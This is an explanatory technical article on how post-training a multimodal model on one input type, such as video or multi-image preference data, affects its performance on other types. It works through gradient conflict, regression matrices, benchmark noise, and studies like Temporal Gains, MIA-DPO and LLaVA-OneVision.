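# Capability and safety trade-offs across input types in the post-training of multimodal models

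## How one model handles many input types, and what a trade-off means

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one form of input. Current models take text, single images, sets of images, video, speech and very long documents, and most of them answer in text. Developers train such a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the network learns to predict raw data. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

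An input type is the form in which a request reaches the model. Post-training data usually come in one input type at a time, such as questions about videos or maths problems in text. Training on videos may improve the model's handling of still photographs, damage it or leave it unchanged. Researchers call any resulting change in an untrained ability transfer, whether good or bad, and the loss of an existing ability forgetting. A cross-input regression is a drop in performance on one input type after training aimed at another. Safety raises the same problem, since a model that has learned to refuse a typed request may not refuse it when it arrives as a picture or a recording.

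### From pixels and sound to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The layers don't require the vectors to come from text, so a model can also take in a picture if another component converts it into vectors of the right length.

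The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba with the usual design. A vision encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. A small network, the merger, then combines every four neighbouring patch vectors into one and projects the result to the width that the language model uses for text, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. An image of height H and width W therefore becomes H × W / (14 × 14 × 4) tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the example of an image of 896 by 896 pixels, which becomes 1,024 tokens. These vectors enter the model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it.

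The model processes video the same way, except that the encoder groups frames in pairs. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) gives the example of an eight-frame clip, with each frame resized to 700 by 1,092 pixels. Each of the four pairs produces 3,900 patches, for a total of 15,600, and the merger reduces these to a quarter as many tokens, or 3,900. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) treats a still image as two identical frames so that photographs and video can share one encoder.

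Speech needs its own encoder. The Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder that produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or 22,500 for an hour. *OmniVinci* (2025) reports 25 tokens a second for its encoder, or about 90,000 for an hour. A very long input is a long sequence of tokens, up to 256,000 in Qwen3.5-Omni, and its length doesn't require a separate encoder. It can come from an hour of speech or a stack of contracts.

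### Why training on one input type reaches the others

The encoders differ by input type, but they all feed into a single language model, often called the backbone, which holds most of the weights. Qwen2-VL's vision encoder has 675 million weights in every version of the model, including the one with 72 billion.

Training adjusts weights in small steps. For each batch of examples the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which the error on those examples (the loss) rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. If the batch holds videos, the step lowers the loss on videos. But photographs pass through the same weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gains, Spatial Costs*, write out the consequence. Let g be the gradient of the image loss, h the gradient of the video loss and η the size of the step. After one small step on video,

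change in image loss ≈ −η (g · h).

The product g · h is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way, and then training on video also helps with images. When it is negative, the same update lowers the video loss and raises the image loss, even if nothing is wrong with the training. The formula holds for one small step and does not determine the sign for a given pair of input types. Only experiments can settle that, and for video and still images, experiments often show a conflict.

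Two studies give direct evidence that the backbone can carry such effects by itself. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA, an early open model, on one image dataset. Its results on other image datasets improved at first, but with more training it began to hallucinate (assert things the image did not support), even when the image encoder was frozen. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) worked with Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates images. Their training did not change either of its image encoders, so any damage they found came through the backbone.

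Damage can also spread through encoders when developers train them. Qwen3-VL's first pretraining stage updates only the merger, but the three later stages update every weight, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some newer designs share more of the model across input types. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), images, audio and video pass through one common encoder, and only thin layers at the two ends are specific to each input type.

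However, a model that uses the same weights for all input types can handle some types worse than others. After the first stage of post-training, Qwen3.5-Omni still gave clearly worse answers to spoken questions than to typed ones. To close the gap, the Qwen team added a stage that trains the model to answer a spoken question as it would if the question were typed.

### Post-training and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, token by token. The answers may come from people or from another model, and developers call training on another model's answers distillation. The model learns the style and length of the answers along with their content.

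Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting far from it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a checker or a reward model scores each one. A checker can be a program that compares a maths result with the known solution. A reward model is a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Training then updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

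Released models go through several of these stages in a row. Qwen3-VL went through SFT on long worked reasoning, then distillation, then RL. The part of Qwen3.5-Omni that produces speech also went through DPO. Developers save the weights between stages, and each saved state is called a checkpoint.

Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a few. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method, also called LoRA, that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow side is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of W's 16.8 million. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that, in experiments on code and maths, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Still, tokens of every input type pass through W + BA, so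 training few parameters does not guarantee a small effect.

### The regression matrix

A regression matrix records these effects. Its rows are training stages, its columns are input types, and each cell holds the score after the stage minus the score before it. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Stage | Text | One image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on video | −0.4 | −2.1 | +5.0 |
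| Preference training on images | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| RL on text | +3.0 | +0.9 | −0.6 |

The image column sums to +0.3. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training had not hurt image performance, and would miss the 2.1 points lost in the video stage, which later stages happened to recover. Different later stages could have left the loss in place. Colasurdo and colleagues print a similar table, with the raw scores after each of three training runs. Subtracting each row from the next turns it into a regression matrix.

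The cells make sense only if the test in each column stays the same throughout. Six public benchmarks recur in this literature:

| Benchmark | What it asks |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, text only |
| MMMU | College-level questions that come with diagrams, charts or photographs |
| MMStar | 1,500 multiple-choice questions, selected because they need the image |
| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on a wide range of visual skills |
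| MME | Yes/no questions about images in 14 subtasks, with a points total instead of a percentage |
| POPE | Yes/no questions on whether an object is in the picture, a test for hallucination |

These benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Qwen3.5-Omni's larger version scores 79.4 on MMStar but 92.8 on MMBench, so MMBench could still show a loss but hardly any further gain. MME totals are not always comparable across papers, because some add up all 14 subtasks and others only the perception subtasks.

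Evaluators can also measure a model's text ability with perplexity, which needs no test questions. They run the model over a passage, take the probability it gave to each actual next token, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities and raise e to that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Fine-tuning Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA on Welsh Wikipedia lowered its perplexity on Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6, although the added matrices were only 1.9% of the size of the weights they modified.

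### What a comparison can prove about cause

Suppose a cell shows a fall. What it proves depends on what the developer held fixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested models before and after one round of SFT on 20,000 videos. When a model is given the same tests before and after a single training stage, that stage caused any difference in the results beyond noise. But a stage combines data, learning rate, number of steps and choice of weights to train. A before-and-after comparison doesn't show which of these caused the harm, or whether an equally long round of training on something else would have caused it too.

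To isolate the effect of one ingredient, a developer has to run the training stage twice and change only that ingredient. Colasurdo and colleagues did this with a model they had already trained on Welsh text and were now training to draw in an anime style. One run left the model's text predictions unconstrained, while the other added a penalty whenever those predictions moved away from the original model's. Perplexity on English Wikipedia text ended at 229.8 without the penalty and 13.53 with it, against 13.71 for the original model. Repeating the unconstrained run from a different random start gave about 270, so the missing constraint explains the gap, not luck in training. However, the penalty used text from the same collection as the test passages, which may make it look more effective than it is, and all the runs used one 7-billion-parameter model.

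Outsiders rarely have either kind of evidence, but they can compare a released model with its predecessor or a close relative. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* itself compares Qwen3.5-Omni with a sibling that lacks audio. The larger Omni model scores 0.9 points higher than the sibling on the video benchmark Video-MME and 0.9 lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, it scores 57.0 to the sibling's 62.0. That gap is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that text and vision did not degrade. But adding audio may not have caused it, because the two models also differ in pretraining data and in every later stage of training. Such a comparison can show users how performance would change if they switched models, but not what caused the difference.

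### Lost ability, changed format and noise

A model's score can fall even though it can still do the task. Many scripts that grade multiple-choice tests look for a single letter. A model just trained on chatty video descriptions may give the correct answer in a sentence, which the script marks wrong. Some evaluators avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer.

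The way a capability is measured can determine whether it appears lost. After the unconstrained anime run, Janus-Pro continued an English sentence with nothing but blank lines, but its MMLU score, which Colasurdo and colleagues calculated from option probabilities, fell just half a point, from 47.7% to 47.2%. A test of written answers would have shown total collapse. A further run on medical abstracts restored fluent English, while perplexity on Welsh ended at 40.8, where it had been before the model saw any Welsh. These results don't establish that the English was only blocked and the Welsh was erased, because the abstracts were in English and nobody retrained the model on Welsh to see whether it learned the language faster the second time.

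Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. Colasurdo and colleagues estimate the share of questions a model knows as (ka − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and a is the observed accuracy. Janus-Pro scores 49.2% on MMLU, which gives an estimate of 32.3%, so training could destroy its knowledge of at most that share of the questions.

Then there is noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

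√(p(1 − p)/n).

For Janus-Pro on MMLU, p was 0.492 and n was 1,425, because the team used a subset of the 14,042 questions. The standard error is √(0.492 × 0.508 / 1,425) = 0.013, or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 46.6% to 51.8%. The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error, √(1.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.9 points, so a gap has to reach about 3.7 points before chance is unlikely to explain it. The invented loss of 2.1 points on images would fall below that threshold on a benchmark the size of MMStar, although comparing the two checkpoints question by question can lower the threshold.

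A matrix with more cells is more likely to produce a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance threshold, nine independent cells with no real change have a 37% chance of showing at least one apparent effect. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a published MMLU ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 pairings. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were then no longer significant, even with the full 14,042 questions.

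The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Training the same model again on the same data in a different order gives slightly different weights and scores, and an error bar computed from a single run doesn't include that variation. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated only the image run in each of their sequences, so their other results each come from a single run.

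## Fine-tuning on video and the loss on still images

Zhang and colleagues concluded that training a model on videos raises its video scores, while its image scores often stall or drop. They call this pattern the temporal trap. It would be surprising, because a video is a series of still images, and training on videos might be expected to improve performance on photographs too, or at least not harm it. Their average scores support the conclusion only weakly. Some of their subtask scores appear to show much larger changes, but those need careful reading.

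Each model in the study went through supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 videos from ten public collections. Most examples were multiple-choice questions, the rest were open-ended questions and descriptions, and none used still images. The team compared three 7-billion-parameter models (Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and the older LLaVA-1.5), then four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL from 3 to 72 billion parameters, then four frame budgets (8, 16, 32 or 64 evenly spaced frames given to the model from each video).

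Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8 frames per video raised its score from 51.19 to 54.41 on Video-MME and from 44.22 to 47.56 on Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from lecture videos. Its still-image scores fell from 62.07 to 61.67 on MMStar and from 88.03 to 87.82 on POPE. The MMStar fall is a net loss of six correct answers out of 1,500, about a third of the benchmark's standard error. In a question-by-question comparison, that loss would be significant only if almost no other answers had changed. The POPE fall is also smaller than one standard error. The gain on Video-MME, which has 2,700 questions, is harder to attribute to chance.

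LLaVA-1.5 did far worse. It finished at 28.87 on MMStar, where random guessing among four options would score about 25, and its scores fell in 19 of the 20 MMBench subtasks. LLaVA-NeXT-Video did better than LLaVA-1.5 but worse than Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues credit Qwen2.5-VL's stability to its pretraining on mixed images and video. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways and no run isolates the effect of that pretraining. The paper reports neither the learning rate nor any repeat runs. Too high a learning rate can damage a model whatever the data, so the training settings may have contributed as much to LLaVA-1.5's decline as the video did.

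### Celebrities, text and reasoning

The most striking result in the study is a fall of 54.71 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for recognising celebrities on MME. MME has two yes/no questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200. The celebrity subtask has 170 pictures, so the fall is equivalent to 62 of them going from two right answers to one. That is far more than chance would explain, and it accounts for most of the 65 points the model lost across all 14 subtasks.

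But MMBench also tests celebrity recognition, with multiple-choice questions, and there the same model barely moved.

| Subtask, before → after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, MME | 165.0 → 110.3 | 136.5 → 84.1 | 135.9 → 55.3 |
| Celebrities, MMBench (%) | 97.0 → 96.7 | 64.1 → 69.2 | 68.9 → 27.5 |
| Reading text, MME | 185.0 → 155.0 | 140.0 → 87.5 | 147.5 → 50.0 |
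| Reading text, MMBench (%) | 94.9 → 95.5 | 54.5 → 62.8 | 54.5 → 51.9 |
| Commonsense reasoning, MME | 141.4 → 149.3 | 117.9 → 115.7 | 112.1 → 76.4 |
| Code reasoning, MME | 162.5 → 170.0 | 57.5 → 42.5 | 75.0 → 50.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video lost 52 points on one benchmark and gained 5 on the other, whereas a model that could no longer recognize famous faces should do badly on both. The benchmarks use different pictures, which could explain part of the gap. More likely, at least for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, training on videos changed how readily the models answer yes or no when given a name. A model that answers no to every name gets one of the two questions about each picture right, but never both. Comparing the number of yes and no answers before and after training would show whether this explanation is right, but the study doesn't report those counts.

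LLaVA-1.5 shows the same thing more clearly. After training, its MME scores for reading text, arithmetic, translation and code were all 50.00. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 50, because it gets half the questions right but never both questions in a pair. A fixed yes or no can't fully explain the losses, since its multiple-choice results collapsed too, but some of the apparent loss of vision is probably a loss of the ability to answer in the expected form.

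Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning held up better than perception and may even have benefited from the cause-and-effect sequences in videos. The results give little support for such a benefit. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 7.5 points each on MME's arithmetic, translation and code subtasks, but each subtask has only 20 pictures, and one more right answer adds 7.5 points if it completes the pair of questions about a picture. On MMStar the model improved on relations between objects (72.58 to 77.42), engineering (41.30 to 45.65) and geography (46.55 to 51.72), by two or three questions each, and it lost seven questions on everyday reasoning. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored lower on all four MME reasoning subtasks, by 32.5 points on translation. Qwen2.5-VL's loss on reading text is also less substantial than it looks, since 30 points on MME can come from four pictures.

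After the same training, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored about as well as before on most image benchmarks, or slightly better. The team reads this as a sign that scale protects a model from losses on images. It also shows attention maps for a question about whether a picture contains a bird. After training, the smaller model's attention scatters, while the larger models' attention stays on the bird. That is one example, and the scores from 3 to 32 billion parameters rose and fell without a clear trend. The 7-billion-parameter version's losses on MMStar and POPE were already within the noise, so the near absence of loss at 72 billion is weak evidence that size made the difference.

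### When a step on video must raise the image loss

The approximate rule for a single training step depends on the product of the image gradient g and the video gradient h. Zhang and colleagues turn it into a precise condition. A step of size η on video moves the weights from θ to θ − ηh. By Taylor's theorem, the image loss at the new weights is

old image loss − η (g · h) + (η²/2) hᵀHh,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the image loss at some point along the step. It measures how sharply the loss surface curves. Suppose the curvature is never larger than β in size. Then the last term can't be lower than −(β/2) η²|h|², where |h| is the length of h.

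Now let g · h be negative. The middle term is then positive and pushes the image loss up. As the step gets smaller, this term shrinks in proportion to η, while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to η², so for small steps the middle term wins. The image loss must rise whenever

0 < η < −2 (g · h) / (β|h|²).

A fine-tuning step on video lowers the video loss by roughly η|h|², provided the step isn't too long, even when it raises the loss on still images. For example, a model with two weights might have gradients g = (3, 1) for the image loss and h = (−1, 2) for the video loss, so that g · h = −3 + 2 = −1. A step with η = 0.01 moves the weights by −ηh = (0.01, −0.02). To first order, the image loss changes by 3 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.02 = +0.01, and the video loss by −1 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.02 = −0.05.

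A lower learning rate makes each step less harmful, but thousands of small steps in a conflicting direction still add up, and a training set without still images does nothing to correct the damage.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the image loss to rise. A developer usually trains on video late, when the model is already good at images. Its weights may then be close to a minimum of the image loss, where g is nearly zero and the sign of g · h hardly matters. Near a minimum the surface curves upwards, so a step in almost any direction raises the image loss, whatever the new data are. Mixing in still images should help in both situations, because training then minimises the image loss too.

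### More frames, more conflict?

Zhang and colleagues go on to argue that the number of frames can decide the sign of g · h. They split the video gradient into a part that serves images and videos alike, a part that serves only the understanding of time, and random noise. The time part gets a weight α(m), which grows with the number of frames m. On average, then,

g · h = a − α(m) b,

where a is the help that images get from the shared part and b is the harm from the time part. Training on video helps images as long as α(m) b is smaller than a.

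In an invented example, a = 0.5, b = 0.4, and α is 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for 8, 16, 32 and 64 frames. The average product is then 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training would improve the model on still images at 8 or 16 frames and make it worse at 32 or 64, so the threshold is 32 frames.

Everything in this argument depends on assumptions that the study did not test. The team reports no measured gradients, so nobody knows whether the time part really works against images, whether its weight grows steadily with the number of frames, or whether the noise averages out. If b is zero, there is no threshold at all. The algebra shows that a threshold could exist. Whether one does is a question for the results with different frame budgets, here for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

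| Frames in training | MMStar | POPE | Video-MME, as many frames at test | Video-MME, 8 frames at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video training | 62.07 | 88.03 | – | 51.19 |
| 8 | 61.67 | 87.82 | 54.41 | 54.41 |
| 16 | 62.00 | 87.93 | 58.74 | 54.52 |
| 32 | 62.20 | 88.20 | 61.30 | 55.67 |
| 64 | 62.27 | 87.89 | 61.93 | 55.26 |

MMStar scores move in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. They are lowest after training on 8 frames and rise with each increase in frame count, ending above the starting model's score. POPE and MMBench scores rise and then dip, while MME stays below its starting score throughout. The differences on MMStar and POPE are too small to refute a threshold, but they don't support one either.

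The last two columns address the other half of the claim, that training on more frames makes a model better at video. Going from 8 to 64 training frames raises the score by 7.5 points when the number of test frames also increases, but by 0.85 points when every model is tested on 8 frames. So most of the apparent benefit comes from the extra frames at test time. On MVBench, a benchmark of short clips, the models trained on 16 or more frames did worse than the one trained on 8 when all were tested on 8 frames (about 63.1 against 64.62).

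### One image copied to imitate a video

Qwen2.5-VL-7B generally scored lower on MME, MMStar and MMBench after video training, even when the still images were given the same structure as the training videos. Zhang and colleagues copied each test image 8, 16, 32 or 64 times and gave the copies to the model before and after training. They were checking whether scores on still images drop only because a single picture is an unfamiliar input after training on 8-frame sequences, with no loss of visual ability.

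This makes a mismatch in the number of frames an unlikely cause. A change in answering habits is still possible because the questions and the grading stayed the same, and a model that has come to answer "no" too readily will also do so when given eight copies.

Even without any video training, the original model's MMStar score also fell with copies of the same image, from 62.07 with one image to 60.20 with 8 copies and 58.00 with 64. The drop at 8 copies was more than four times the drop from fine-tuning on 20,000 videos. The team takes the decline as support for using fewer frames in training, but it shows only the effect of redundant input at test time, not whether redundant frames in training do lasting harm.

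### Giving each sample only the frames it needs

The proposed remedy, Hybrid-Frame, chooses a frame budget for each training example. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, estimates how many frames are needed to answer a question, using the text of the question and its answer but not the video. A question about the colour of a car gets 8 frames, and one about why a glass broke gets more. Of 74,500 question-answer pairs, the model assigned 8 frames to 57,604, 16 to 11,394, 32 to 5,365 and 64 to 137, for an average of about 11.

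After training with these budgets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.33 on MMStar and 88.20 on POPE, slightly above its scores before any video training. When tested on 8 frames, it scored 54.96 on Video-MME, compared with 54.41 for the model trained on 8 frames throughout. On Video-MMMU, the method did best when tested on many frames. With 64 frames it scored 55.91, compared with 51.44 for fixed 64-frame training. The choice of allocator mattered somewhat, as a version that ignored the question and compared neighbouring frames using the image encoder DINOv2 scored only 61.40 on MMStar.

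On still images, Hybrid-Frame's advantage over fixed 8-frame training is ten MMStar questions out of 1,500, which is again within the noise. The theory behind the method doesn't explain this advantage well. If redundant frames cause the harm, training on 8 frames throughout should be safest, yet Hybrid-Frame uses more frames on average and scored higher. The formal argument for adaptive budgets compares only budgets large enough for the question, so it explains why an easy question shouldn't get 64 frames, but not why giving a hard one 32 should improve results on still images.

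The LLaVA-1.5 results are better evidence that the method protects image performance. Hybrid-Frame scored 32.47 on MMStar and 75.66 on POPE, compared with 29.40 and 73.40 for the best fixed budget, 32 frames. On Video-MME, however, Hybrid-Frame scored 52.41 and the fixed budget scored 59.90. The trade-off therefore remained here, as the method moved the balance back towards images but lost a good deal on one of the two video benchmarks.

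### Training on images and video together

Many developers avoid the problem by never training on video alone. The cleanest test of that approach comes from Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5*, which describes a family of video models from Apple. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on images, on 600,000 video samples and varied only how many image samples they added. With no images, the model scored 64.2 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and 61.6 on OCRBench, another test of reading. With half as many images as videos, it scored 69.2 and 66.2. Adding more images, up to three times the number of videos, made little difference to TextVQA, where scores stayed between 69.3 and 69.7.

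Adding images did not reduce video performance, as the Video-MME score rose from 53.2 with videos alone to 54.4 with twice as many images as videos. The runs with images were also longer, so both the amount of training and the data mix changed. Still, longer training alone seems unlikely to restore the ability to read signs and labels. Because the vision encoder stayed frozen, the drop in still-image performance in the video-only run must have come from changes to the language model or the small network that feeds it.

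Xu and colleagues also compared their full models before and after the joint stage, at three sizes and on nine image benchmarks, and 23 of the 27 scores rose. The largest fall was 3.6 points, for the 3-billion-parameter model on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended answers. To check whether longer training explained the gains, they ran a second stage on images alone, but this did not close the gap. However, the joint stage also raised the maximum image resolution from 1,280 by 1,280 pixels to 1,536 by 1,536, which could well account for some of the improvement.

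The better-known example is LLaVA-OneVision, which its developers present as a single model that is strong on single images, sets of images and video at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, first trained it on 3.2 million single-image samples and saved a checkpoint. They then continued with about 1.6 million samples, of which 31% were single images that they drew again from the earlier set, 43% were sets of images and 26% were videos. Their tables give scores for both checkpoints:

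| Benchmark | 7B, images only | 7B, after mixed stage | 72B, images only | 72B, after mixed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 60.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| MMMU | 47.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| MMBench | 81.7 | 80.8 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| MathVista | 56.1 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| MME, total points | 2,109 | 1,998 | 2,269 | 2,261 |
| Video-MME | 55.0 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 66.2 |

Scores on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures, improved a lot at 7 billion parameters, and most other changes on still images were small in either direction. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost 111 points on MME, more than the 65 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost after training on video alone. By MME alone, the mixed recipe did more damage than the video-only one, though MME may be unusually sensitive to the answer style a model learned most recently. Li and colleagues did not run a version of the second stage without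 images, so their comparison shows that the mixed stage did little harm overall, but not whether the images prevented harm.

VideoLLaMA3, from a research group at Alibaba, gives weaker support. Its developers added video captions to a fine-tuning stage that otherwise used images, and were surprised to find that image understanding improved. A later stage concentrated on video, and we can't infer its effect on still-image performance from the caption result. DAMO-NLP-SG's *VideoLLaMA3 7B Image* (2025), a model page, lists separate image models next to the video models of the same size. If the video model started from the image one, comparing the two on image benchmarks would roughly measure that effect.

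Mixing images into video training has worked better in some cases than in others. *MoE-ViE* (2026) describes an image encoder, trained to match pictures with text, that lost much of its accuracy on images after plain fine-tuning on video. Adding images to the video stage recovered part of the loss but limited the gains on video. The remedy was to keep a frozen copy of the encoder from before the video stage. During training, both versions process a random frame from each video, and a penalty grows as their outputs diverge. The encoder can then learn to combine frames without greatly changing how it processes each one.

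The order of training may matter as much as the mix of data. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained first on raw video and then on image-and-text instructions. On all ten image benchmarks, it beat a model that had only the instruction training, by 5.1 points on average and by 8.2 on chart questions. Learning from video evidently doesn't have to hurt a model's handling of still images, but here the images came last, so the final stage trained the skill that the image benchmarks measure.

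## Preference training on one image, several images and text

DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model, a safeguard that plain supervised fine-tuning lacks. Two studies that used DPO on questions about several images report that preference pairs about single images did little to improve multi-image performance or reduced it, while pairs about several images preserved single-image performance. The studies' tables only partly support these findings.

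### The DPO loss and what it leaves unconstrained

Each DPO example consists of a prompt x, which may include images, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss on the example is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability assigned by the frozen copy, the reference model. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

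The number β controls how far the model can move from the reference. As the gap between the two answers widens, the example has less effect on the weights. With β = 0.1, this effect halves only after the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Small changes per token can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For two answers of 100 tokens, a change of about 6% per token is enough.

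The loss comes from a more general objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference. This divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own answers, and penalising it limits how far the model drifts from the reference. But the objective covers only the prompts in the training set, so if they all contain several images, it doesn't measure how the model's answers to text-only or single-image prompts change.

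DPO's loss measures even less, since it is computed from two stored answers per prompt. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs cases in which a model trained with DPO drifts arbitrarily far from the reference model, because the loss does not constrain answers outside the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead estimates drift on unlabelled answers from the current model.

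### Building pairs with several images

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024) introduced DPO for multi-image questions in *MIA-DPO*. They noted that an earlier model, Mantis, had lost 4% on average on single-image benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning on multi-image data, and hoped preference training would avoid this loss.

Their method adds unrelated pictures to ordinary single-image questions. In one format, the model receives two to five pictures in sequence and a question that names one of them by number. In the other two formats, it receives a single composite image, either a grid of pictures or one picture inside another. The chosen answer is the correct one from the original dataset. To find rejected answers, the team has the model answer the question several times and measures what share of its attention to the images falls on the right picture. An answer is rejected if that share is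 0.7 or less with two pictures, or 0.5 or less with four or five. Low attention doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, so some rejected answers may be correct.

Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, object that these questions tell the model where to look. They built 20,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 follows MIA-DPO, with a question about one named picture among distractors.
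- Level 2 requires a comparison of named pictures. The model judges whether people in different photographs are related, or does arithmetic with shapes counted across several images. A program generates the right and wrong answers.
- Level 3 requires a search, as in "Caption the image containing a peacock". The chosen answer is a caption of the right picture by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The rejected answer is what the same model writes when asked to caption the images with no target named.

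These pairs don't depend on one model's mistakes, so the same data can train different models. In *Zooming from Context to Cue*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to MIA-DPO and use captions of whole image sequences. Their rejected answers leave out a picture, describe one too briefly or swap two captions.

### Checking the asymmetry against the untuned model

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared their methods with three others that used single-image preferences. LLaVA-RLHF used reinforcement learning, HA-DPO used GPT-4 to correct hallucinations, and POVID used GPT-4V to insert plausible errors into correct answers.

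| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images per preference prompt | Multi-image average | MMStar | POPE | Average of seven single-image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 43.7 | 32.9 | 85.9 | 51.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | One | 41.0 | 31.6 | 80.8 | 48.0 |
| HA-DPO | One | 41.6 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 51.3 |
| POVID | One | 26.4 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 52.5 |
| MIA-DPO | Several | 47.1 | 32.9 | 87.2 | 51.7 |
| S2H-DPO | Several | 48.97 | 33.6 | 85.7 | – |

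The multi-image average covers BLINK (a test of visual perception), Mantis-Eval, and NLVR2 (judging whether a statement about two photographs is true). All three single-image methods score below the untuned model, so the first half of the asymmetry holds on average.

The evidence that single-image preference training harms multi-image performance looks weaker in the individual scores. On BLINK, LLaVA-RLHF and HA-DPO scored 40.8 and 38.6, above the untuned model's 37.1. POVID's collapse comes partly from a score of 21.4 on NLVR2, where guessing would give 50, which suggests that the grading script rejected the form of many answers. LLaVA-RLHF also lost 3.6 points on single-image benchmarks, so the damage was not specific to multi-image questions. The three methods also differ from MIA-DPO in the source and style of their answers, and neither study compared versions of one recipe that differed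 only in the number of images.

Liu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they trained LLaVA-1.5 on 20,000 examples of each format separately. On five benchmarks (the same three plus MMMU and the video benchmark MVBench), the average rose from 40.4 to 42.6 with sequences, 42.4 with grids and 42.7 with one picture inside another. The model receives the last two formats as a single image, yet they helped about as much as sequences. So single-image preference data can help with multi-image questions, at least when the image contains several scenes that the model has to keep separate.

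The claim that multi-image data spare single-image performance rests on more benchmarks. MIA-DPO's results before and after training are:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternLM-XC2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 32.9 → 32.9 | 59.7 → 61.1 |
| ScienceQA | 66.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 96.2 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 → 32.1 | 48.7 → 46.7 |
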